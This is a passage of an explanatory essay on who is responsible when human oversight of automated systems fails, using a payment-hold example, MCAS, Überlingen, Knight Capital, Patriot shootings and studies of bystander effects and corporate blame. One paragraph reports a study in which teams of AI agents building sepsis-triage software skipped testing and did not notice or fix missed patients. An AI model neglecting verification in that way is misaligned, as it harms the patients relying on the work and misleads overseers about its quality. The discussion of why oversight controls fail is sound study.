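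Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date generally falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

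An investigator therefore cannot find that a provider breached Article 14 in 2026. The article is still useful evidence of what a careful designer could have known to do, because the Act became law in 2024. The payment software would probably not count as high-risk. Aircraft come under separate aviation rules, although the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in aviation.

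### When the customer chose the settings

A designer may say that the system was safe and the customer configured it badly. Volvo could fairly have said this after the Tempe crash, because Uber had its own engineers and had disabled the car's emergency braking.

The defence is weaker if the customer did not know what depended on the setting. Suppose the payment software allowed any window from 5 to 60 s, and the vendor delivered it set to 8 s under the label "processing delay". A firm that left the setting alone would not have knowingly given up its chance to stop a payment. The vendor knew, or should have tested, how long officers needed, and could have put that figure beside the setting. Boeing could not shift responsibility to the airlines in this way either, because the airlines did not know about the slow response in its simulator.

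Sometimes a customer knowingly chooses a short window. A firm that sends thousands of payments of a few euros each may reasonably prefer speed to a working veto. The vendor may allow this, but the software should warn the firm that officers will usually be too late to stop a payment, and the vendor should stop advertising the Hold button as a safeguard. If the firm goes ahead anyway, most of the responsibility for the short window passes to whoever at the firm chose it. Whether the vendor must compensate people for a defective product is a separate question.

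### When the authoriser relied on experts

Authorisers have to rely on experts, because nobody on a risk committee can repeat every test. Delaware law therefore protects directors who rely in good faith on experts, provided that the directors chose those experts with reasonable care and reasonably believed the matter was within the experts' competence. But this protection applies only if someone has advised the directors. According to the shareholders, Boeing's board had not arranged any regular reports on aircraft safety that it could have relied on.

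Boeing used a similar defence for the design itself. It told the House committee that engineers and pilots had considered whether a faulty sensor might activate MCAS repeatedly, and had decided from their "collective expertise" that crews could manage it and no redesign was necessary. The group was well qualified to judge how the aircraft would behave, but Boeing needed to test airline crews to find out how quickly they would understand a cockpit full of conflicting alerts. Boeing also had a test result that should have made the group less confident.

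The chief project engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor. He told the committee's staff that he had learned of the ten-second response only while preparing for their interview. His ignorance makes it less likely that he knowingly accepted the danger. But his approval was supposed to mean that someone senior had considered the main ways the system could fail. He needed no special expertise in pilot behaviour to ask what would happen if a sensor gave a false reading.

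The payments committee can say it relied on the vendor to use accurate timing equipment and enough trial participants, but that does not excuse its failure to compare 6 s with 4.5 s, since it had both figures. If the vendor had falsely reported a fastest response of 3 s and the members had no reason to doubt it, they would have a much better defence. They should still have asked how many people took longer than 4.5 s.

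## What deployers and supervisors owed

A deployer runs a system every day after a committee approves it once. The supervisor has to notice when staffing, workload or settings leave the operator unable to stop an action. A deployer can make a designer's working control useless, although the three queues made no difference in the payment case.

### How a workable control becomes useless

Suppose the vendor had given officers 26.5 s to respond, enough for all ten people in the trials, who took 11 s on average. If each queue produces 60 alerts an hour at random times, an officer with one queue will still be handling an earlier alert when 18% of new ones arrive. With three queues, the officer will start late on 55% of alerts, even though the window is the same length.

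A deployer can also change a setting in a way that uses up the time a person has to respond. If managers raise the alert threshold to reduce false alarms, the software may need more evidence before it warns anyone, and an alert that used to appear at 3 s may appear at 15 s. If they leave the threshold low, people who see many harmless alerts may stop examining them, as in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

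Poor training lengthens the required time, since an officer who has never used the Hold button has to work out during an emergency what it does. Speed targets discourage officers from using it at all. If the firm pays them by the number of batches they release, every hold costs them money. Officers may also lack the authority to act alone. If they must phone a manager before holding more than a million euros, the call is part of the required time, and a 40 s call would take longer than the whole 26.5 s window.

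### Experiments on review work

The design of a review task can change how many errors people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, supposedly from an AI, which participants had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, and they rejected fewer figures and missed more errors than the others.

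They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. But overall accuracy can be the wrong measure for a deployer. In the earlier payment example, one missed fault cost as much as 480 needless holds. A firm that wants officers to explain their holds should let them press the button first and fill in the form afterwards.

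Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect in this experiment, although the bonus was just £0.75 and went only to the most accurate tenth. Difficulty may have mattered more than effort. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Among those who had answered an earlier survey, people who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Participants had no deadline and spent about a minute on each table, so the experiment didn't test how fast people can review under pressure.

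People may also misunderstand what oversight involves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which experts oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the marks. They later proposed focusing on cases where they expected the AI to do worst, such as unusual answers and tests with no points or full points. A deployer who staffs for spot checks but never tells the overseers what to check may give them far too little time.

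*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a three-month field study, found that the challenges of a real oversight task included repetition and not knowing what effect interventions had. A payments officer who never hears whether a hold prevented a loss has a similar problem and can't learn from experience which alerts matter. Better screens can't solve this unless someone finds out what happened to each batch and tells the officer.

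### The signs a supervisor should follow

A supervisor can detect most of these problems from ordinary records, before anyone loses money.

| Sign | What to compare | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | Each response with the time available for that alert | A window too short for some operators or shifts |
| Refusal rate | The share of actions people stop with the share known to be faulty | Approval from habit |
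| Near misses | Late stops with what would have happened if the action had been faulty | A failing control that has not yet caused harm |
| Approvals after execution | The time of approval with the time of the action | A gate that does not hold anything back |
| Workload | Alerts per person with the time each one takes | Too few staff |

Suppose audits show that 2% of flagged batches are faulty, but officers hold only 0.3% of flagged batches. The officers are then missing at least 85% of the faults. If nobody knows the true fault rate, the supervisor can plant faulty test batches, which the software never sends, and count how many the officers hold.

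Near misses are easy to overlook because nothing bad happened. If an officer presses hold on a correct batch two seconds too late, the supervisor should count that press as a failure, because a faulty batch would also have gone through.

If nobody had this job in the payment case, the firm cannot use that as an excuse, because the people who deployed the system should have made sure someone was watching it and could stop it.

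### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was responsible for that airspace. The times below are from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

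| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 20 min | The second of two controllers leaves to rest |
| About 12 min | The direct telephone lines go out of service for maintenance |
| 2 min 8 s | An alarm warns controllers in Karlsruhe, who try eleven times to phone Zurich |
| 1 min 43 s | Last moment at which a normal descent would have kept the required separation |
| 43 s | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
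| 36 s | Collision-avoidance systems tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 13 s | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed its collision-avoidance system, so both aircraft descended.

The controller's instruction came a minute too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but BFU found that it would still have prevented the collision if the onboard systems had not reacted. He did not know that their advice conflicted with his instruction. His screen could not have shown the Boeing descending until about 20 seconds before impact, when it was probably too late for him to work out a safe instruction.

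The controller had a better chance earlier, when both aircraft were at the same height and in radio contact with him more than three minutes before the deadline for a normal descent. BFU concluded that regular monitoring should have revealed the conflict and that one controller could in general have handled the three aircraft in his airspace. But to guide the third, a delayed airliner approaching another airport, he had to move between two workstations with different radio frequencies and radar scales while trying to reach the airport on a faulty backup telephone.

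The maintenance had also disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. His screen did not show that the alert was off. He had not read the written instructions about the work, but they did not mention this effect. Three colleagues were in the room to support him or the technicians, but he did not know what their tasks were.

Managers had known for years that one controller worked alone on quiet nights. Skyguide's predecessor had scheduled three controllers so that two could work while one rested. After staff shortages reduced the shift to two, the controllers kept taking long breaks. The company's written procedure for working alone by day required a chief controller to watch the workload and send help, but there was no chief controller at night.

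In May 2001 the same controller had already let two aircraft come too close while working without a colleague. After two other near misses under the daytime procedure, Swiss investigators and the regulator questioned the practice. Skyguide's Zurich centre replied, without objectively assessing the risks, that it was common elsewhere.

In September 2007 a court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. Three managers received suspended 12-month sentences, and the leader of the maintenance project was fined 13,500 Swiss francs, according to Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty*. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) also mentions 90 days in jail, probably because the fine was set as 90 daily units of 150 francs. The court acquitted four others, including the controller who had been resting, The Independent reported.

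Some of the defendants blamed the controller on duty, but the judge said none of them could rely on the idea that someone else might have prevented the disaster, according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*. The court found that two controllers on duty could have avoided the collision, and that the managers knew the maintenance would make the job harder. The case against the managers, as deployers, is strong because they could have required a second controller and knew that there was often only one.

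The court did not try the controller because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash had stabbed him to death in 2004.

### Knight Capital

Firms sometimes stop an automated system too late because they have no plan for stopping it. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American securities regulator, describes the sequence of events.

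| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using an old trading function but leaves it on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the code that tells this function when an order is complete, and does not retest it |
| Late July 2012 | A technician installs new software on seven of eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 | The first of 97 automated e-mails reports an error |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending unwanted orders |
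| During the next 45 min | Staff remove the new software from the other seven servers, which makes things worse |
| About 10:15 | The orders stop |

The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. On the eighth server, the setting still switched it on, and the old function no longer registered when an order was complete. The function turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, about 1,500 a second.

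Staff had two chances to prevent or limit the loss. E-mails naming the old function arrived for 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not read them, so it would be unfair to treat the first e-mail as a usable warning to whoever was on duty. But the firm had chosen what counted as an alert, and requiring someone to check such messages could have prevented the loss.

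After 9:30, senior staff could see large positions building up in one account, and someone could have disconnected the trading system. If the trades came at a steady rate, disconnecting it after five minutes would have prevented eight-ninths of them. The technicians had no procedure for when to disconnect it, so they tried to repair the software while it was still trading. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders.

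Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

The SEC applied its 2010 market access rule to Knight. The rule requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. These controls must act before a trade happens, so they don't depend on how quickly anyone reacts. Brokers must review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight relied on people watching a screen that showed trades only after they had happened.

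Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case the first enforcement action under the rule. Its order was against the firm, not the technician who had missed a server. The SEC faulted Knight for not requiring a second person to check the installation. It also found the chief executive's certificate defective, because the chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive had believed the controls complied.

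### The Patriot shootings

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve a launch, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then an American F-18, killing three aircrew.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes the second shooting in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the first shooting, commanders had units put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the units were in automatic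 mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

The director's order came before the launch and was necessary for it, so it was not a late click. The standby arrangement meant that the order would let the system fire, and so counted as approval, but the director either did not know this or had forgotten it.

After the launch, an operator could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board concluded there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley calls that conclusion hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. To decide who was right, one would have to compare the missile's flight time with the time the director needed to recognise the mistake using only what the screens showed that day.

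The Army had good reason to expect such mistakes. In 1992 Hawley had written a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, and urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious about automatic mode. The Army instead reduced crews' training and experience. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that operators had learned to trust the software and that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises.

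That trust was especially dangerous because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 allied flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have given about four false warnings along with the nine real ones. A crew could therefore have been wrong to trust a warning even if it knew that the system identified 99.99% of aircraft correctly.

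More human control also reduced protection against missiles. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to obtain this before a ballistic missile arrives, so the change effectively took Patriot out of the fight. A commander who requires approval for every shot therefore has to consider the people the system would otherwise have protected.

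### Command responsibility

International criminal law can hold commanders responsible for crimes they failed to prevent. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable for crimes by subordinates if:

1. The commander had effective control over them. Courts ask whether the commander could in practice prevent or punish the crimes, so rank alone is not enough.
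2. The commander knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances at the time, should have known.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or stop the crimes, or to refer them for investigation.

The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control, although judges disagree about how close this link must be. The test of knowledge is stricter for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

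The doctrine of command responsibility does not fit the Patriot shootings, because it applies only when subordinates commit an international crime, such as deliberately attacking civilians. Mistakenly shooting down a friendly aircraft is not normally such a crime. The doctrine also concerns control over people, but a commander may have full authority over a crew that cannot stop its own weapon.

Any supervisor can still be judged morally by what they controlled and what they knew. A Patriot commander in the field could decide whether units used automatic mode, but could not redesign the software or lengthen the Army's courses. The commander was not to blame for ignoring Hawley's paper unless it, or a similar warning, had reached them or should have. After the first shooting, however, commanders knew that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile, and they responded by ordering the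 launchers to standby. The remaining question is whether they should also have made sure that everyone giving orders understood what "ready" would do.

### Article 26 and Singapore's framework

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out what an organisation that deploys a high-risk system must do. Its main duties are to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
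- monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- report serious incidents immediately.

The Executable Company's *Responsibility Before Automation*, an essay on automation in business, argues that the conditions for overseers raise practical questions about what overseers can see and change, and what happens when they say no. Time is not among the conditions, although it could reasonably count as support. Unless it does, a trained officer with full authority but only 4.5 s to act would seem to meet the standard. The duty to suspend use matters more in such a case, because it applies even if the provider chose how long the officer had.

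The postponement of the provider's duties also covers Article 26, which can meanwhile serve as evidence in the same way.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance what an AI agent can access and do, allocate responsibility among the people involved, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns that people may trust an agent too much, and recommends training overseers and auditing whether their oversight works. Following this advice would require a firm to have an approval step and to test whether it works in use.

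### The defence that no one reported a problem

Supervisors often say that nobody told them anything was wrong. This is a good defence if they could not have seen the problem themselves and had arranged a reasonable way to hear about it. If the vendor kept the only logs and falsified the times of late holds, a supervisor who had regularly asked for those times would have a strong excuse.

The defence is much weaker if the evidence was in records that the supervisor was supposed to read. Suppose officers pressed Hold too late 40 times in a year, but every batch turned out to be correct. Nobody lost money, so nobody complained. The supervisor could still have found all 40 by comparing the time of each press with the time the batch left.

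When faults are rare, a lack of complaints is also weak evidence that a control works. If two batches a year are faulty, two years without a loss show only that the control worked four times. A control that fails half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of doing the same.

People may also have reasons to keep quiet about problems. The BFU found that some Zurich controllers distrusted Skyguide's internal reporting scheme because they suspected the company might use reports to punish them. Managers who know this can't take a lack of reports as evidence that all is well. They have to give people a safe way to report problems, and look for problems themselves.

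A deployer also cannot rely on other companies to publicise their failures. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Many incidents would not belong in such filings, which are meant to inform investors, but a deployer who relies on them to learn of a fault will probably miss it.

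Sometimes the supervisor knew about the late holds and reported them to someone with the power to lengthen the window or suspend the system. If that person refused because of the cost, the supervisor has a good defence, and the person who refused cannot claim that no one reported a problem.

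## Shared fault and the responsibility of the organisation

The vendor, the head of payments and five committee members all had a part in making the window too short for the duty officer to act in time, and each can blame the others. In psychology, "diffusion of responsibility" means that people act less readily when they believe that others could act. It can also mean that so many people in an organisation contributed to an outcome that it is hard to say who was at fault.

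### Why people in groups respond late

The best-known experiments followed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 people had watched and done nothing, though later research has questioned that account. Darley and Latané suspected that the number of witnesses partly explained the reported inaction, and tested this in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They sat students alone in small rooms for a discussion over an intercom, where all the other speakers were recordings. One speaker then seemed to have an epileptic seizure. The students could not find out what anyone else was doing to help.

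| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Sought help before the voice cut out | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 s |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 s |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 s |

Each student was less likely to help when others seemed to be listening, but a real victim would also have had more possible helpers. If each of n listeners has a chance P of helping, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. By the time the voice cut out, that chance was about 85% in all three conditions. But after 45 s, about half of the lone listeners had responded, and none of those who believed four others were listening had. In a payment system with a window of a few seconds, a delay like that has the same effect as no response.

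Darley and Latané suggested three reasons for the delay. The duty to help seems to fall on nobody in particular, any blame will be shared, and each person can assume that somebody else is already acting. The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned, and many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

The groups were small, but later work supports the main result. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger et al., 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, probably because people recognise such emergencies sooner. A payment alert looks like any other message on the screen, so people may not recognise its urgency as quickly.

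Outside the laboratory, victims often get help. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of help by about 10%. This is compatible with the experiments because the study measured whether anyone helped, not how likely each person was to help. The conflicts also lasted more than three minutes on average, in places where bystanders could see one another. Three officers at separate screens with a few seconds to respond would have neither advantage. A firm that adds officers should therefore assign each alert to one of them, because otherwise all three may wait for someone else to act.

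Teams of AI agents can behave similarly. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With three of the five models, the team's software caught 35 to 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference. They accounted for much less in a second task, building a news recommender. All the models came from Anthropic.

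Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with power to change any part of it, and to give the team a written safety specification.

### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. Thompson rejects two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone equally, because both ignore what each person did and knew.

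By Thompson's own test, people are responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson adds that executives are responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as when a company rewards its staff for finishing a dangerous job quickly.

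Computers make the problem worse. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, which she and her co-authors updated in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). The first is that a system is the work of many hands. The payment software may rely on a fault detector from another company, which may have trained it on data from a third, and the failure may lie in how the parts fit together.

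The second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, whose developers can describe any particular misdiagnosis as expected. The vendor could likewise say that some faulty batches will always get through. If so, that is a reason to give officers enough time to stop them.

The third barrier is blaming the computer. "The system released the batch" is accurate, but it leaves out who set the system to release batches after 8 s. The fourth is ownership without liability, in which a company sells software and keeps the rights to it but disclaims responsibility for damage the software causes. An investigator should treat this disclaimer as evidence of who agreed to bear a loss, not of who was careless.

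People who work with AI describe the same difficulties. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) analysed 27 interviews with technical, legal and other specialists, along with 15 publications, and sorted the obstacles to accountability into 20 themes. The spread of responsibility between or within organisations was the second most frequent theme in the interview passages, after unclear regulation. One engineer described a defence open to AI developers: "I am just using someone else's component."

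Another theme is "nominal responsibility", in which someone is formally responsible for a decision but has no authority over it. The duty officer's position was close to this. Nguyen and colleagues coded only three interview passages under this theme, but they warn that these counts do not measure how common a problem is.

They also argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try. This claim applies only while the arrangement stays as it is. A firm that gives its officer no real authority could give the officer some, and whoever decided against doing so can be asked why.

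### "My part was small"

Each committee member's vote had a degree of causal responsibility of 1/3, but each member may still deserve more than a little blame. A well-known example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover supports this. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry, and it is hard to believe that the bandits have become innocent.

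One member's carelessness does not reduce another's. If five members each fail to compare 6 s with 4.5 s, each has been completely careless about that comparison, and a sixth careless member would not change that. The excuse mistakenly treats blame as a fixed amount to be divided, like a debt of 2.4 million euros that five people share without each having to pay all of it.

It helps to describe precisely what each person is responsible for. Thompson notes that there may be no one person responsible for all the environmental harm from an oil spill, although someone may well be responsible for skipping a safety precaution at the well. In the payment case, "the loss of 2.4 million euros" is too broad a charge against one committee member, but the member can answer the charge of having approved the system without comparing two numbers in the proposal.

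A person who played a small part is less to blame if they had little knowledge or control, like a clerk whose only job was to deliver the proposal to the committee.

### "I relied on the others"

Relying on a colleague, like relying on an expert, can be a good excuse if the colleague was assigned the task, had the skill to do it and showed no sign of neglecting it. The excuse fails when the organisation asked several people to check the same thing so that they would not depend on one another.

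According to Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, if one inspector finds 70% of faults, two who work independently should find 91% and three should find 97.3%. By the same reasoning, if each of the five committee members had an independent 70% chance of noticing that the officer had too little time, all five would miss it about once in 400 cases. If four of them left the reading to the fifth, the committee would miss it 30% of the time.

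In practice, second checkers sometimes make less effort. Cymek had people search images for rare targets, either alone or in pairs who worked one after the other. The second person spent significantly less time searching when they could see what the first had marked, but showed no sign of reduced effort when they could not. The second check was still worthwhile, because in both experiments pairs found more targets than people working alone.

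Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, found a similar effect with a machine as the first checker. Forty-two students looked for defects on circuit boards, and half of them received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected. The robot missed five defects. Students working after it found 3.3 of the five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. The students with the robot still looked over almost all of each board and rated their own effort as high, so they may have believed they were checking properly.

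An investigator should therefore be gentler with the person who relied on an earlier check and stricter with whoever arranged the checks. A manager who wants two independent opinions can hide the first from the second reviewer. A committee member has less excuse than the students, because comparing two figures needs no sustained attention.

### "My objection would have changed nothing"

Five members approved the payment system when three votes were enough, so each can say that their own vote made no difference. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected this excuse in a 1990 criminal case.

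The case concerned a company whose subsidiaries sold sprays for treating leather. From late 1980, customers reported coughing, fever and breathing trouble after using them, and some needed hospital treatment for fluid in the lungs. The company's chemists could not identify a harmful substance. In May 1981 the managing directors held a special meeting and decided unanimously not to recall the sprays unless further tests revealed a genuine defect or a demonstrable risk to consumers. Instead, they chose to improve the warnings on the cans. More people fell ill after the meeting.

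The directors argued that nobody had proved what was harming the customers. The court held that such proof was unnecessary if the evidence ruled out every other explanation for the illnesses. It also held that the directors had a duty to recall a product that they had put on the market and that was injuring people.

Only the directors together could order a recall, so any one of them could claim that the others would have outvoted him. The court held that each director had to do everything possible and reasonable to bring about the recall. One who did not helped to cause the harm, even if his colleagues would have refused. Otherwise each director could escape liability by pointing to the equally wrongful conduct of the rest. For the injuries after the meeting, the court also treated the directors as having acted together, so each was responsible for the joint decision.

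Thompson makes much the same argument against officials who say that someone else would have done it anyway. The excuse clears one person by assuming that the others would be responsible, but each of them can use it too, which leaves nobody responsible. German scholars have disputed how the court's reasoning fits the ordinary but-for test, which no single director's vote satisfies, but the moral argument does not depend on that test.

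Being unable to prevent the loss excuses the duty officer but not a committee member, because the member's vote was part of the decision that brought about the loss, whereas the officer's late press did nothing to send the money. Also, nobody could have stopped the batch once the alert appeared, but the committee could have rejected the system at any time before approving it. The only obstacle for one member was the other members' willingness to do the same wrong thing.

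The excuse also assumes that the other votes were fixed. A member who had said "the fastest person took 6 s, and the officer will have 4.5" might have changed several votes, because the objection was simple and correct. An investigator should therefore ask what each member said before the vote as well as how they voted.

A committee member who raised the problem, asked for a longer window and voted no did what the role required and is not to blame for the approval. Whether that member should then have gone to the chief executive or a regulator depends on how serious the danger was and whether anyone there could have acted. If lives were at risk, recording a dissent and doing nothing more would rarely be enough.

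### When an organisation is itself responsible

Sometimes every individual has a fairly good excuse, yet the organisation has plainly behaved badly. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can be a moral agent in its own right. He based this on the corporation's "internal decision structure", meaning its posts and powers and the rules that determine which decisions count as the corporation's.

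If the five committee members vote for the payment system at a properly called meeting, the firm has approved it, for the reasons in the proposal. An informal agreement over lunch that the system is a good idea would not count as the firm's approval. A member may have voted yes only to please the head of payments, but that was not the firm's reason. French concluded that a corporation can have intentions of its own, and so can be responsible for acting on them.

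Christian List and Philip Pettit give a different argument in *Group Agency* (2011), based on how groups combine judgements. Suppose a firm may approve a system only if the officer has enough time to respond and the alerts are reliable. Three people judge the two requirements.

| Member | Enough time? | Reliable alerts? | Should the firm approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
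| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Each member is consistent, but a majority finds each requirement met, and a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows, which is that the firm should approve the system. The firm has to choose a procedure. If it votes directly on whether to approve the system, it rejects the system while officially holding that it meets both requirements. If it votes on each requirement and draws the conclusion from the results, it approves a system that two of its three members think it should reject.

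List and Pettit argue that a group that wants to be consistent over time must sometimes hold views that most of its members do not. It then makes sense to treat the group as an agent. On their account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about what is at stake, and can control which option it takes. The payments firm meets these conditions because it had the trial results and the available time, as well as a committee with the power to say no. A crowd of strangers on a beach does not meet them because it cannot make decisions as a group.

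Suppose the firm votes on each requirement and approves the system, and Carla turns out to be right about the time. Ben and Carla can say that they opposed approval, and Anna can say that her opinion alone would not have been enough. Pettit calls this kind of result a "problem of no hands", in which the group is responsible but none of its members is.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, object that people draw such conclusions too quickly. The example partly supports them. Anna and Ben both judged that the officer had enough time, and an investigator can ask whether they did so carelessly. All three could see the result before the system went into use. Someone also chose the voting rule. The firm can still be responsible for the approval, but an investigator should look at all of this before concluding that nobody else is.

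### The objection that only individuals can be blamed

Many people find it odd to blame a company. A company feels no guilt and acts only through people. If it pays a fine, the money comes from shareholders, or from employees and customers who may have had no say. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued that moral responsibility for a corporate act belongs to people, because every such act begins with some person's intention and bodily movement.

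Defenders of corporate responsibility can accept that companies act only through people, but they deny that those people's separate faults always explain the whole failure. Suppose the firm sends the trial results to one department and the system's timings to another, and requires nobody to compare them. Replacing every employee with someone more careful might make no difference, because each new employee would see only one of the figures. The fault lies in how the firm divides the work, and it will remain until the firm changes its procedure, even if every current employee leaves.

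A company's lack of feelings is a better reason not to treat it exactly like a person. But it can still receive a complaint, examine its conduct, admit a fault and change its rules, which is much of what people want when they blame someone. Thompson thinks the dispute matters little in practice, because courts can fine an organisation and the public can condemn it even if it is not a moral agent, and individuals will have to respond either way.

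Thompson objects to holding only the organisation responsible. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individual in its 567-page report. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of culprits would have split the commission. Thompson sympathises but thinks the omission made the report a worse guide for officials, who could not tell which failures came from organisational structure and which from people who had done their jobs badly.

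An investigator can separate the individual's fault from the organisation's by asking whether a competent replacement, with the same information, workload and authority, would probably have made the same mistake. If so, most of the fault lies in how the work was arranged, and the investigator can then ask who knew about the arrangement and had the power to change it. If not, blaming "the culture" excuses a careless person.

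### How criminal courts attribute fault to companies

Many crimes require a guilty state of mind, so courts need a rule for deciding whose mind counts as the company's. English courts traditionally look for the company's "directing mind and will", which usually means its directors and other people at the top.

*Tesco v Nattrass* (1971) shows how narrow this test is. A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, because the manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was not part of the company's directing mind. His fault was therefore not Tesco's, and Tesco escaped conviction because it had a proper system for supervising its shops. The test makes large companies harder to convict than small ones, because directors of large companies are further from daily decisions.

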